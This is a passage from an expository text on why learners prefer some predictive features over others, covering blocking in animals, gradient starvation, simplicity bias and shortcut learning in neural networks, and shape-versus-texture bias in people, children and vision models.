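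John Kruschke's ALCOVE, a 1992 model of how people learn categories, includes learned attention in a small neural network. It stores the examples it has met and compares each new item with them. The similarity between a new item x and a stored example h is

exp(−c Σ a_i |x_i − h_i|)

where a_i is the attention to feature i and c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If the attention to position is zero, two stars in different corners count as the same. ALCOVE learns these attention values by gradient descent on its errors, which makes it a precise version of the attention weighting that Goldstone described. For the same reason, it can't solve the problem of two cues that always agree. Once the model answers every training picture correctly, it has no error with which to move its attention to the intended feature.

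### Fifteen failures to find blocking

The delta rule mathematically guarantees blocking in a one-layer network, but blocking is less predictable in animals. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reported 15 experiments on mice and rats, none of which showed a statistically significant effect. Taken together, the results were nearly eight times as likely if there was no blocking as if there was. The last experiment closely copied a published study that had found blocking.

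Maes and colleagues accept that blocking is real but think it depends on conditions nobody has identified. They also suspect that unsuitable control groups produced some of the published results. Kamin's main control rats, for instance, skipped the first phase and so received 8 shocks instead of 24. Maes and colleagues gave their own control animals a first phase with a different cue.

Soto replied in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* that the failures were unsurprising. In ten of the experiments, both cues were sounds, and several recent theories predict weaker blocking when cues are similar, such as when they come from the same sense. An animal may treat two sounds as a whole and learn about them together. In three other experiments, even the control animals barely reacted to the cue, so there was almost no learning to block.

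Salience may explain some of the remaining results. In the first experiment, the cue that should have been blocked was a tone, and mice in both groups feared it strongly. In the second and third, it was a flashing light, and neither group feared it. Soto suggests that the tones were much more salient to the mice than the lights. In *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, Seraganian (2022) makes a similar point. He also objects that Maes and colleagues averaged several test trials without shocks, during which both groups would lose their fear. This objection is weaker, because Kamin had written that counting all four of his test trials would not change his conclusions.

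In *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, Maes, Krypotos and colleagues replied that other researchers had often found blocking with two cues from the same sense. The theories that Soto cited can produce either result, depending on how strongly the animal is assumed to merge the cues. Maes and colleagues also estimated that each of the ten experiments had at least a 70% chance of detecting an effect of the size found in comparable studies. If so, the probability of missing it ten times in a row is at most 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. That calculation assumes the published effect sizes are accurate, but they may be too large if researchers tended to publish only their successes.

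Blocking can also be weak in people. In *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations*, 200 people learned to predict allergies. Their average allergy rating was 0.55 for the blocked cues and 0.61 for the control cues, a difference of only 0.15 standard deviations.

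## Why do neural networks prefer some features to others that predict just as well?

When two features always agree, a one-layer network still gives some weight to the less available one. A network with more layers can leave that feature almost unused even though it predicts just as well, partly because the weights of successive layers multiply one another. This effect can occur even in a very small network.

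### What a second layer changes

As in the earlier example, a network sorts pictures into two groups, coded +1 and −1, using two features that each always predict the group correctly. This time, the stronger feature is 2 in group +1 and −2 in group −1, while the weaker feature is 1 in group +1 and −1 in group −1.

With one layer, the saliences would be 4 and 1 (the squares of the values), and the features would again supply 80% and 20% of the output.

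Now give each feature its own path through two layers. The feature's value s passes through a weight a and then a weight b, so the path contributes s × a × b to the output. This network is still linear and can't compute anything that the one-layer network couldn't, but it learns differently. If e is the error that remains after adding both contributions, gradient descent changes the weights by

Δa = η s b e

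Δb = η s a e

How fast a weight grows now depends on the other weight in its path. If a and b start out equal they stay equal, and at each step both grow by the fraction η s e. This is like compound interest, with the stronger feature earning twice the rate of the weaker one. By the time the weaker path's weights have grown by a factor of g, the stronger path's weights have grown by g² (as long as the steps are small). If all the weights start at α, the error reaches zero when

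2(αg²)² + (αg)² = 1

For starting weights of 0.1, this gives a g² of about 6.8.

| Stage of training | Weaker path's weights | Stronger path's weights | Weaker feature's contribution | Stronger feature's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Partway | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| End | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

If the starting value is 0.01 instead, g² has to reach about 70, which gives the stronger feature even more time to pull ahead. Adding a third weight to each path has a similar effect. The last column of the next table shows the output in a conflict test, where the stronger feature points to +1 and the weaker one to −1.

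| Network | Stronger feature's share | Weaker feature's share | Output in a conflict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 80% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Two layers, starting from 0.1 | 93% | 7% | 0.86 |
| Two layers, starting from 0.01 | 99% | 1% | 0.99 |
| Three layers, starting from 0.1 | 99% | 1% | 0.99 |

Depth matters less if the weights start out large. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) studies networks like these, but gives each feature a second, mirrored path that counts negatively, so the output starts at zero. Adding these paths to the example and starting the weights at 1 brings the shares back to 80% and 20%, because the weights change too little for their growth to compound.

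A larger starting weight on the weaker feature can also cancel the stronger feature's advantage. If the weaker feature's path starts at 0.1 and the stronger one's at 0.01, the two finish with exactly equal shares. In simulations with eight features and three layers, *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) found that the network learned one feature at a time, and that raising a feature's starting weight could make the network learn it first.

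The example depends on both features sharing one error. Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, analysed a similar network whose features were independent, so each had its own error to correct. Suppose the right weights for two such features are 2 and 1, and both start at 0.01. In the two-layer version, when the larger weight has covered 90% of its distance, the smaller has covered only about 30%, but the network eventually learns both. Depth makes the network learn features one after another, and the weaker feature stays behind permanently only if the stronger one has already removed the error they share.

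Gissin and colleagues also showed that networks with two layers need extremely small starting weights to learn in clearly separate stages, whereas networks with three or more layers can do so from more realistic starting weights. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (2026) proves that a non-linear network can learn in stages even without small starting weights, and that some components then grow to the detriment of others. Real networks also don't keep a separate path for each feature. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) describe learning as a race between pathways, which tends to be won by those that serve several purposes.

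### Gradient starvation and simplicity bias

By 2020, machine learning researchers had two names for this kind of competition. The older is gradient starvation. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed a formal theory of it in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

Their theory concerns cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use. With two groups, the pull that a training example exerts on the weights is proportional to

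1 / (1 + e^m)

where m is the size of the output in the direction of the right answer. An example the network knows nothing about has an m of 0 and a pull of 0.5. Once a strong feature has raised m to 5, the pull is about 0.007. Any other feature in that example has to learn from what is left. The pull never quite reaches zero, so the weaker feature keeps growing, but ever more slowly.

Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated this with two crescent-shaped groups of points. When the crescents overlapped slightly from left to right, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. They then moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them. The network now used only the horizontal position, which left its boundary very close to some points. Training for longer didn't help, and neither did several standard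 remedies, such as penalising large weights.

By their definition, one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features differ in strength and occur in overlapping sets of examples. The proof assumes two groups, two features and a very wide network whose weights hardly move during training, so it leaves out the compounding in the two-layer example, which would make the competition more uneven.

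They also proposed a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs instead of large weights. This keeps a strong feature from pushing m so high that the examples stop contributing, and on the crescents it restored the curved boundary. In the one-layer example, it can't help with two features that agree on every picture, because the penalty depends only on the total output, so the shares remain 80% and 20%.

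Starvation isn't always harmful. If the dominant feature still predicts well in new conditions, failing to learn weaker ones may keep the network from fitting coincidences in the training set.

This preference is also called simplicity bias, the tendency to find simple rules first and often to stay with them. Researchers had mostly treated it as a strength that explained why networks work well on new data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argued that it could also do harm, and defined simplicity in a way they could check before training. A feature is simpler if a rule based on it needs fewer straight pieces to separate positive from negative examples. The rule needs one piece if all the positive examples lie on one side of zero and the negative examples on the other, and four if positive and negative examples alternate in five bands.

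The researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and 49 complex ones, each of which predicted the answer perfectly. They then shuffled features among the test examples to see which ones the networks relied on. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, but shuffling all 49 complex features didn't affect it. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was missing.

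The same thing happened with images. Each image had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it couldn't rely on the digit.

In a further experiment, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while the complex ones were always right. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. The one-layer learner did better, since it eventually stopped using a salient cue that was sometimes wrong. The networks scored between 98% and 100% on the training examples, so they had probably memorised most of the exceptions. This would have removed the errors that could have taught them the better features.

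### Varying availability and predictivity separately

In Pezeshki and colleagues' theory, a feature's strength depends on both how well it predicts and how easily the network picks it up. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built data in which they could vary each property separately.

Each example had two hidden values, a core feature and a potential shortcut feature. The core feature predicted the example's group 90% of the time. The researchers set the shortcut to predict the group up to 90% of the time and multiplied its size to make it more available. They mixed both features into 100 input numbers and trained networks on 3,200 examples.

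To find out which feature a network used, they tested it on 900 combinations of the two values, spread evenly over their range. If A_s is the share of its answers that match the shortcut feature and A_c the share that match the core feature, their measure amounts to

reliance = |2A_s − 1| − |2A_c − 1|

A network that uses only the shortcut always agrees with it and agrees with the core feature half the time, so its reliance score is 1. A network that uses only the core feature scores −1. Some reliance on the shortcut is reasonable if it carries extra information, so the researchers subtracted the reliance of the best possible linear rule for the data from the network's and called the difference the shortcut bias.

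When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. If the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. When the shortcut was 64 times as large but only 85% predictive, deeper networks were more biased toward it. One hidden layer with a non-linear function was enough to produce some bias, whereas linear networks had relatively little.

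Availability also depended on how many non-linear layers a feature passed through before it reached the network. In another experiment, both features had the same size, but the researchers passed the core feature through extra random layers. Networks then preferred the other feature.

The results also held for simple images of a circle and a square, whose colours gave the two values. ResNet-18, a standard image network, preferred the shape that covered more pixels, even when that shape was less predictive.

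Hermann and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The kind of bird predicted the right answer 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell sharply, and much more than an ideal classifier's would. Making the bird larger, removing patches of the background or turning the background grey all made the network rely more on the bird. These changes didn't alter how well the background predicted the answer, so they are good evidence that availability itself affects which features a network uses.

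### A straight-line shortcut against an XOR rule

The experiments show that networks prefer simple features, but they don't prove that training must produce this preference. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves it for one case. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on a small batch of examples at a time.

In their data, every input is +1 or −1. The intended rule is an exclusive or (XOR), so the answer is +1 when the first two inputs differ and −1 when they match. The third input is a shortcut that agrees with the answer except in a small share λ of examples. The other inputs are noise.

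The first two inputs help the network only when it combines them. Across their four possible combinations, each input agrees with the answer exactly half the time, so its average product with the answer is zero. The shortcut's average product with the answer is 1 − 2λ, or 0.8 if one example in ten is an exception, so gradient descent can use it immediately.

LaBonte and Muthukumar followed a two-layer network through training. At first, the weights on the shortcut and on the XOR rule both grow by a constant percentage per step, but the shortcut gets an additional push that is larger by about the square root of the number of inputs. The shortcut soon determines almost every answer, so ordinary examples produce very little error for the rest of training, and this suppresses the XOR rule much as gradient starvation does. After as much training as it would have needed to learn XOR without the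 shortcut, the network is almost always right on ordinary examples and almost always wrong on exceptions.

The proof applies as the number of inputs becomes very large, and it requires exceptions to become ever rarer as this happens. With a fixed share of exceptions, the network may recover. In simulations with 100 inputs and enough exceptions, some of its units learned the XOR rule later in training, while others kept the shortcut. (This separation may help to explain why retraining only a network's last layer sometimes works.)

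The researchers also derived a formula for when the XOR rule overtakes the shortcut in an idealised single-unit network. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, it gives the following times, in units of one divided by the learning rate.

| Share of exceptions | Time until the XOR rule overtakes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13 |
| 1% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 404 |

Shah and colleagues' networks never recovered, even though their simple feature was wrong on 5% of examples. One difference is that LaBonte and Muthukumar's network received new examples at every step, so it couldn't memorise the exceptions. If this explains the different results, a network that goes through the same training set many times may be more likely to keep a shortcut, but neither paper tested this.

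### Shortcuts in the network's kernel

Another way to find out which features a network will learn first is to ask how training on one picture affects its answers to others. The neural tangent kernel measures this. For pictures x and x′ it is

K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w) × (∂f(x′)/∂w)

summed over all the weights w, where f is the network's output. If K is large, a step that raises the output for x also raises it for x′.

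The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of output across pictures that the network can learn independently of one another. Each has an eigenvalue λ (not the λ of the XOR proof). In a very wide network trained on squared error, the error in a pattern shrinks over time as e^(−ηλt), so a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue takes a tenth of the time to learn.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analysed a linear network trained on clustered data, with most examples in clusters that share the shortcut feature. It showed that larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut sooner.

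They also found that the shortcut keeps more influence after training has finished. Suppose the clusters lie in perpendicular directions. If a cluster holds a share π of the examples, its centre is one unit from zero and the average variance within clusters is v, the weight on its direction ends up as

π / (v + π)

If a shortcut cluster has 45% of the examples and a cluster of exceptions has 5%, their weights are 0.47 and 0.09 when v is 0.5, so the shortcut counts about five times as much. When v is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. The imbalance therefore matters much more when examples within a cluster vary a lot, as Lim and colleagues point out they do in real pictures. They also showed that the shortcut can still dominate under spectral decoupling.

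The mathematics covers only linear networks, but tests on small non-linear networks and on ResNet-18 gave similar results. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues depended mainly on the background. In this analysis the shortcut is available because it is common, which doesn't explain why a network would prefer one of two equally common features.

Hermann and colleagues used the same kernel to prove that linear networks are unbiased with respect to availability, meaning that rescaling a feature doesn't change the form of the learned function. The form can't change because a linear kernel has only one relevant pattern in their set-up. That pattern still weights each feature by the square of its size. This result is therefore consistent with the worked example, where the one-layer network weighted the features 4 to 1 and gave the stronger one 80% of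 the output.

Their experiments with linear networks don't contradict the example either, because the two features sometimes gave different predictions. This lets a linear network find the best weighting if it trains for long enough.

The theorem predicts that networks using ReLU, a common non-linear function that replaces negative values with zero, will favour the more available of two equally predictive features. When predictivity differs, the comparison depends on each feature's size multiplied by the distance of its group averages from zero. This distance is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time, so the less predictive feature would be favoured if it were more than about 24% larger. The preference could still be weak, because the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of the theorem's measure. The proof also assumes very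 little variation within each group, which is the assumption Lim and colleagues consider unrealistic.

### Why colour beats shape

None of this explains why colour is more available to a network than shape. Perhaps the network can't detect shape at all. Jarvers and Neumann (2024) tested this in *Teaching deep networks to see shape* by training networks from scratch on simple images.

In one set of images, the first group contained horizontal rectangles in red or blue, and the second contained vertical rectangles in green or magenta. A network could use either shape or colour to tell the groups apart. Other sets used L and T shapes, or replaced colour with slanted stripes. The researchers chose the colours so that no simple threshold on red, green or blue would separate the groups. The colour rule was itself a kind of XOR, which makes the comparison less biased towards colour.

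Four widely used networks learned these tasks perfectly while ignoring shape. On grey shapes they did no better than chance, and when shape and colour conflicted, they followed colour almost every time. The results were the same with the stripes.

Jarvers and Neumann then trained new networks on grey shapes alone.

| Network trained only on grey shapes | Horizontal or vertical rectangle | L or T |
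|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | near 100% | near 100% |
| VGG-19 (convolutional) | 98.2% | 84% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 75.5% | failed to learn |
| Small fully connected network | 55.4% | 51.9% |
| Vision transformers | 50% | 50% |

The fully connected network and the vision transformers, which compare patches of an image with one another, could hardly have used shape in the original task, so their use of colour was not a preference over a feature they could have learned just as well. The transformers' failure to learn the shapes is surprising because other researchers have found that transformers use shape more than convolutional networks do. The plainness of the images may have contributed, and transformers already trained on ordinary photographs could learn the shapes.

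The small convolutional network could learn shape almost perfectly, but didn't when colour was available. To find out why, the researchers compared its kernels during training with those of two other networks, one that had learned only colour and one that had learned only shape. Its kernels were closer to the colour network's throughout training.

One explanation is that training averages the weight changes produced by different images. If a unit responds weakly to red, every red rectangle changes its weights in much the same way, whatever the rectangle's shape or position. These changes add up, and the unit soon becomes a good detector of red. Every rectangle also has vertical edges. But for a unit that responds to vertical edges, the change from each image depends on the rectangle's colour and the background's brightness, so many of the changes cancel out.

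The kernels support this account. In the colour network's kernel, images that required similar changes mostly belonged to the same group. The shape network's kernel had few such clusters, and the stripe network's kernel fell between the two.

If averaging is the problem, making each image change fewer weights should help. The experiments included a convolutional network with spatial competition, in which nearby positions compete so that uniform areas become inactive and distinctive places stand out. Fewer units are active for any one image, so two images are less likely to change the same weights. After training on coloured rectangles, this network classified 86.5% of grey ones correctly. When shape and colour conflicted, it classified by shape 68.6% of the time, while the ordinary networks almost never did.

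Spatial competition only partly overcame the network's preference for colour and texture. On striped rectangles the network followed shape in 34.4% of conflicts, and on grey Ls and Ts it scored around 60% after training with colour or stripes. It also did slightly worse on one of the original tasks, with 96.1% accuracy compared with the ordinary network's 100%. Jarvers and Neumann conclude that spatial competition makes colour and texture harder to learn without making shape easier. They think the training procedure itself may have to change.

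Evidence about batch size fits their account. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found that smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias of networks trained on coloured digits. A smaller batch averages over fewer images, so it might preserve more of what is particular to each one. Li and colleagues instead attribute the effect to the extra randomness that small batches add to training. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and both could be.

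### Is "available" just another word for what the network learned?

Saying that a network learned a feature because it was simple or available explains nothing if the only evidence is that the network learned it. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers have to measure availability before training or change it deliberately. They also have to define what counts as a feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work relied on partly artificial data because it had no general and rigorous definition.

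Shah and colleagues avoid the objection for their own data, because they counted the pieces in each rule before training any network. Counting the pieces needed in a rule for recognising a bird would be much harder. Hermann and colleagues' first Waterbirds result is open to the objection, because their evidence that the background was more available was how much the network used it. Their next result avoids this problem, because they correctly predicted that shrinking the background or removing its colour would reduce the network's reliance on it.

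Li and colleagues formally define one feature as a shortcut relative to another if the network wrongly relies more on the first when the two disagree. This definition is useful for detecting shortcuts but can't predict them, because it requires a trained network. It is also very broad. Li and colleagues prove that if a task has a perfectly reliable feature, any network that gets some answers right and others wrong has a shortcut of this kind.

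The most direct answer comes from *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020). They generated images that varied in shape, colour and texture, and tested how well a linear classifier could read each feature from the upper layers of untrained networks. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. When they trained networks on images in which two features always agreed, the networks favoured features in the same order, colour over shape and shape over texture. Sometimes the less favoured feature became harder to read than it had been before training.

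This is a real prediction, but it rests on only two pairs of features. The order of preference also differed from Jarvers and Neumann's, whose networks preferred stripes to shape. "Networks prefer texture" is not a general law, so a trainer would have to measure availability again for each kind of network and each set of images. Someone also has to think of a feature and label it before testing how easily it can be read from an untrained network. A team that had never wondered whether its X-rays showed which hospital they came from would not have known to check.

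## Do people and neural networks pick the same features from the same images?

The networks that Jarvers and Neumann trained relied on colour when shape and colour predicted the answer equally well. People more often rely on shape, and they may continue to do so even when another feature predicts the answer better. In *Feature blindness* (2022), Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers taught people and networks to sort the same artificial objects, then checked which features each had learned.

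### Objects with two useful features

Each object consisted of 30 to 55 coloured patches that formed five horizontal or vertical bars. The arrangement of the bars gave the object its shape, and each of the five categories had its own shape. Each category also had a second distinguishing feature, which depended on the experiment:

- a patch of a certain colour at a certain place in the image
- one bar of a certain colour
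- the average size of the patches
- the colour of the whole object

Twenty-five people took part in each experiment. They saw 300 training images for one second each, chose a category for each one and then learned the right answer. After every 60 training images, the researchers tested them on new images without feedback.

The tests mixed four kinds of image. Some kept both features together as in training, some had only the shape, and some had only the second feature. Conflict images combined the shape of one category with the second feature of another, and the researchers counted an answer to these as correct if it matched the shape. The pattern of scores across the four kinds shows what a person had learned.

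| What the learner uses | Both features present | Features in conflict | Shape only | Second feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | high | high | high | low |
| Second feature | high | low | low | high |
| Both | high | medium | high | high |

People averaged between 70% and 89% when both features were present. If the second feature was a patch, a bar or the patch size, they did well whenever they could use the shape. When they had only the second feature, they scored between 20% and 24%, compared with 20% for guessing.

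The colour of the whole object was the exception. Of the 25 people, 12 relied mainly on shape and 13 mainly on colour. Almost nobody used both, although the average scores suggested that people did.

The main network was a ResNet-50 that had already learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It did well on images with only the second feature and worse on images with only the shape. When the two conflicted, its accuracy was at or below chance. Malhotra and colleagues also calculated that an ideal statistical learner without prior preferences would learn both features. People and networks were both more selective than this ideal learner, and they selected different features.

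### When shape predicts less well

The researchers then scattered the bars in a fifth of the training images, which left those images with no useful shape. The second feature was still in every image. A person who used shape and guessed on the scattered images could expect to get about 84% right (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a person who used the second feature would have got 100%.

People still relied on shape when the second feature was a patch, a bar or the size of the patch, and they scored between 18% and 24% when only that feature was available. When the second feature was the colour of the whole object, 18 of the 25 people now relied on colour. The network came to rely almost entirely on the second feature in all four experiments.

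Cue competition doesn't explain the human results well. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, an image without a useful shape should produce a large error, which should strengthen the second feature. Yet people seemed to learn nothing about the patch or the bar.

To test whether shape was interfering, Malhotra and colleagues removed it from every image and trained four new groups of ten people on 500 images each.

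| The only useful feature | People's accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole object | 98.7% |
| Average patch size | 52.4% |
| Colour of one bar | 21.5% |
| Place and colour of one patch | 17.5% |

The network learned all four features. People could see the patches clearly. In a pilot study, they looked at a highlighted patch and then clicked on the same position in another image, typically missing by only a quarter of a patch's width.

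In a final experiment, the researchers told people which kind of feature to look for and showed them two examples. They also allowed three seconds per image and offered a larger bonus. People still did no better than chance with the single patch or bar.

A minute of instruction was enough in chick sexing, but Biederman and Shiffrar's instructions also explained which shape meant male. Here, people still had to work out which colour or position belonged to which of five categories. Malhotra and colleagues suspect that this was too much for working memory, because people would have to remember the colours of five bars and compare them with those in earlier images. That is plausible, but testing it properly would require varying how much people need to remember.

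### A preference that training can undo

People arrive at an experiment with a lifetime of visual experience. To test whether a lack of similar experience explained the network's choices, the researchers repeated the experiments with a ResNet-50 that had first been trained on pictures designed to encourage the use of shape. This network used shape more, but it still relied on the second feature when that feature predicted better.

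It did so even when the researchers froze 49 of its 50 layers and trained only the last one. The frozen layers must still have carried information about the patches and colours that the last layer could use.

The comparison is limited because the network went through 2,000 images repeatedly until its error stopped falling, whereas people saw a few hundred images once. Malhotra and colleagues accept that some people might have switched to the better feature with much more practice.

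Still, people can select features as narrowly as networks do. Their preferences may protect them from some shortcuts. A person who ignores a coloured patch might also ignore the letter in the corner of an X-ray, which misled the COVID-19 networks. But if the patch were a tumour, ignoring it would be dangerous. A preference for shape helps when shape is the intended feature, but it doesn't help people find out which feature the trainer intended.

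### Where the idea of texture bias came from

The pictures that encouraged the network to use shape came from an earlier study of cats with elephant skin. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They calculated what they called shape bias:

shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

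Answers that matched neither object did not count. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the four networks in the study. The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer predicted the label. Training on these pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81%.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reduced networks' reliance on texture without training them on paintings. Standard training cropped photographs at random, sometimes to as little as 8% of their area. A crop that small often cuts off the object's outline but keeps plenty of its texture, such as fur or bark. The researchers used larger crops, distorted colours, added blur and noise, and trained for longer. Together, these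 changes raised shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2% but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.6% to 71.1%.

Hermann and colleagues concluded that people and networks may differ mainly because they see different data. The experiments with artificial objects complicate this conclusion because the people in them mostly kept their preferences, whereas new data can remove a network's preference if that preference comes from its data.

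### Shape and texture in current models

Several large vision models now follow shape about as often as people do, at least on the original test. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, give these figures:

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 87% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, trained on images with captions | 60% |
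| The same OpenCLIP model, tested on blurred images | 96% |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 99% |

Imagen shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. This may explain why it is so humanlike, which some researchers had attributed to its having learned to generate images. Wolff and colleagues found that blurring the test images had a similar effect on OpenCLIP, without any retraining. They point out that the human eye and the early stages of vision also filter out fine detail, especially when a picture appears only briefly. So people and networks may differ partly in how much texture reaches them.

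The measure is also questionable. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. With clearer images and a different measure, they found that ResNet-50 had almost no preference for either shape or texture. OpenCLIP models preferred shape, as did DINOv2, a family of models trained on images without labels.

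Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticise the conflict pictures in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* for having texture all over the background as well as on the object, which gives networks more texture to use. People in the original study also answered by clicking icons that showed object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one feature at a time instead of setting features against each other. An older kind of ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. People kept 76% after the shuffling, as did a CLIP model trained with captions. The researchers conclude that the older network depended mostly on local shape, such as the outline of a part. They also found that networks trained on satellite images relied more on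 texture, so the result for everyday photographs doesn't apply to every task.

A model can recognise an ear or a wheel without recognising how the parts fit together. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognise the arrangement, using pictures made of 16 square pieces. The same pieces might show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model had to recognise both to score a point, so guessing among the nine categories would succeed about once in 81 attempts.

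The best of 86 models came close to human performance. A SigLIP model, trained on images and text, scored 77.8%. A similar transformer trained on ordinary labels scored 23.6%, although the two were about equally accurate on photographs. Training on the repainted pictures greatly increased shape bias but barely changed the anagram score. This training may have taught networks to ignore texture without teaching them much about whole shapes. That could be one reason it did not make a network learn new objects as people do.

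Smaller models can still favour texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image models mostly followed texture on a small set of images whose shape and texture conflicted, and that adding language guidance during training made them rely more on shape.

Models that can discuss images also have trouble when only the outline is left. *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested 26 of them, including many from 2025, on silhouettes. On a set of 1,160 Pokémon characters, GPT-4.1's score fell from 79% with full-colour pictures to 49% with silhouettes, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 78% to 23%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 65% to 53%.

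Baranwal and colleagues blame a reliance on texture, but a silhouette also lacks colour and internal lines. People find the task hard too. Dedicated fans recognise about 70% of the first generation of characters and almost none of the later ones. Since the first generation makes up about a fifth of the set, a fan would get roughly 14% overall, well below GPT-4.1's score.

### Children and a network

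Adults have had decades to develop a preference for shape. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026) compared a network with 24 children aged five to seven. The children saw six pairs of unfamiliar objects, each for six seconds, and had to learn a made-up word, such as "modi", whose meaning depended on size, shape or surface pattern. The experimenter used the word for one, three or all six of the pairs, and the children then picked out the modis from 12 new objects.

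These are the average scores when the pairs were easy to compare, for instance because two contrasting objects differed only in the feature that mattered:

| Feature that defined the category | Children, one labelled pair | Network, one labelled pair | Children, six labelled pairs | Network, six labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 69% | 91% | 100% | 90% |
| Shape | 100% | 53% | 96% | 80% |
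| Pattern | 100% | 68% | 100% | 90% |

Children did worst on size, while the network did worst on shape. When the objects in a pair differed in several ways at once, children given six labelled pairs scored 48% on size and 90% on shape. The network scored 100% on size and 60% on shape.

Each of the children's averages comes from only about eight children. Qiu and Leong tried to give both learners the same task, but the training program gave the network information that the children didn't get about whether the two objects in an unlabelled pair belonged together. The network also trained for 200 passes. But the children already had years of experience with objects, and the researchers leave pre-trained networks to future work. The opposite preferences are striking, but the experiment can't separate the effect of how each learner works from the effect of what it had seen before.

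### Learning to see through noise

Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, varied a network's earlier experience directly. They mixed grey photographs with random speckle according to the formula

T = wS + (1 − w)N

where S is the photograph, N is the noise and T is the picture that people saw. At w = 1 the picture is clear, and at w = 0 it is pure noise. The researchers measured how large w had to be for people to recognise objects they hadn't seen in training.

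In one experiment, 32 people practised on 400 noisy pictures. Half the people practised on animals and half on inanimate objects such as teapots and jeeps. People got better at recognising new examples of the kind they had practised on but did not improve detectably on the other kind. This contrast was clear in the animal group but weaker in the object group, where it was not statistically significant (p = .099).

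Six standard networks behaved differently. Before practice, they coped with noise much worse than people did. Practice on either kind of object then helped them with both kinds, but most with the kind they had practised on.

Jang and Tong reasoned that people had already learned to see through rain, snow and dust, so they first trained the networks on both kinds of object in moderate noise until the networks performed about as well as people had before practice. Practice in heavier noise then helped the networks only with the kind of object they had practised on, as it had with people.

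An analysis of one network, VGG-19, suggests why. The improvement that applied to all objects arose mainly in its lower layers, while the improvement specific to animals or inanimate objects arose in its higher layers. Once the lower layers could handle noise, more practice could mostly improve only the higher layers. Jang and Tong infer that people's early visual processing was also already well adapted to noise, though they did not measure this in the brain.

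This result is consistent with the experiments in which earlier training on shape failed to make a network behave like people, because the two sets of experiments tested different things. Jang and Tong's earlier training used the same categories and the same type of noise as the later practice, and no second feature made the task easier. Matching experience made people and the network improve in the same way, but they might still choose different features if two were available.

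### Is sorting still pictures perception?

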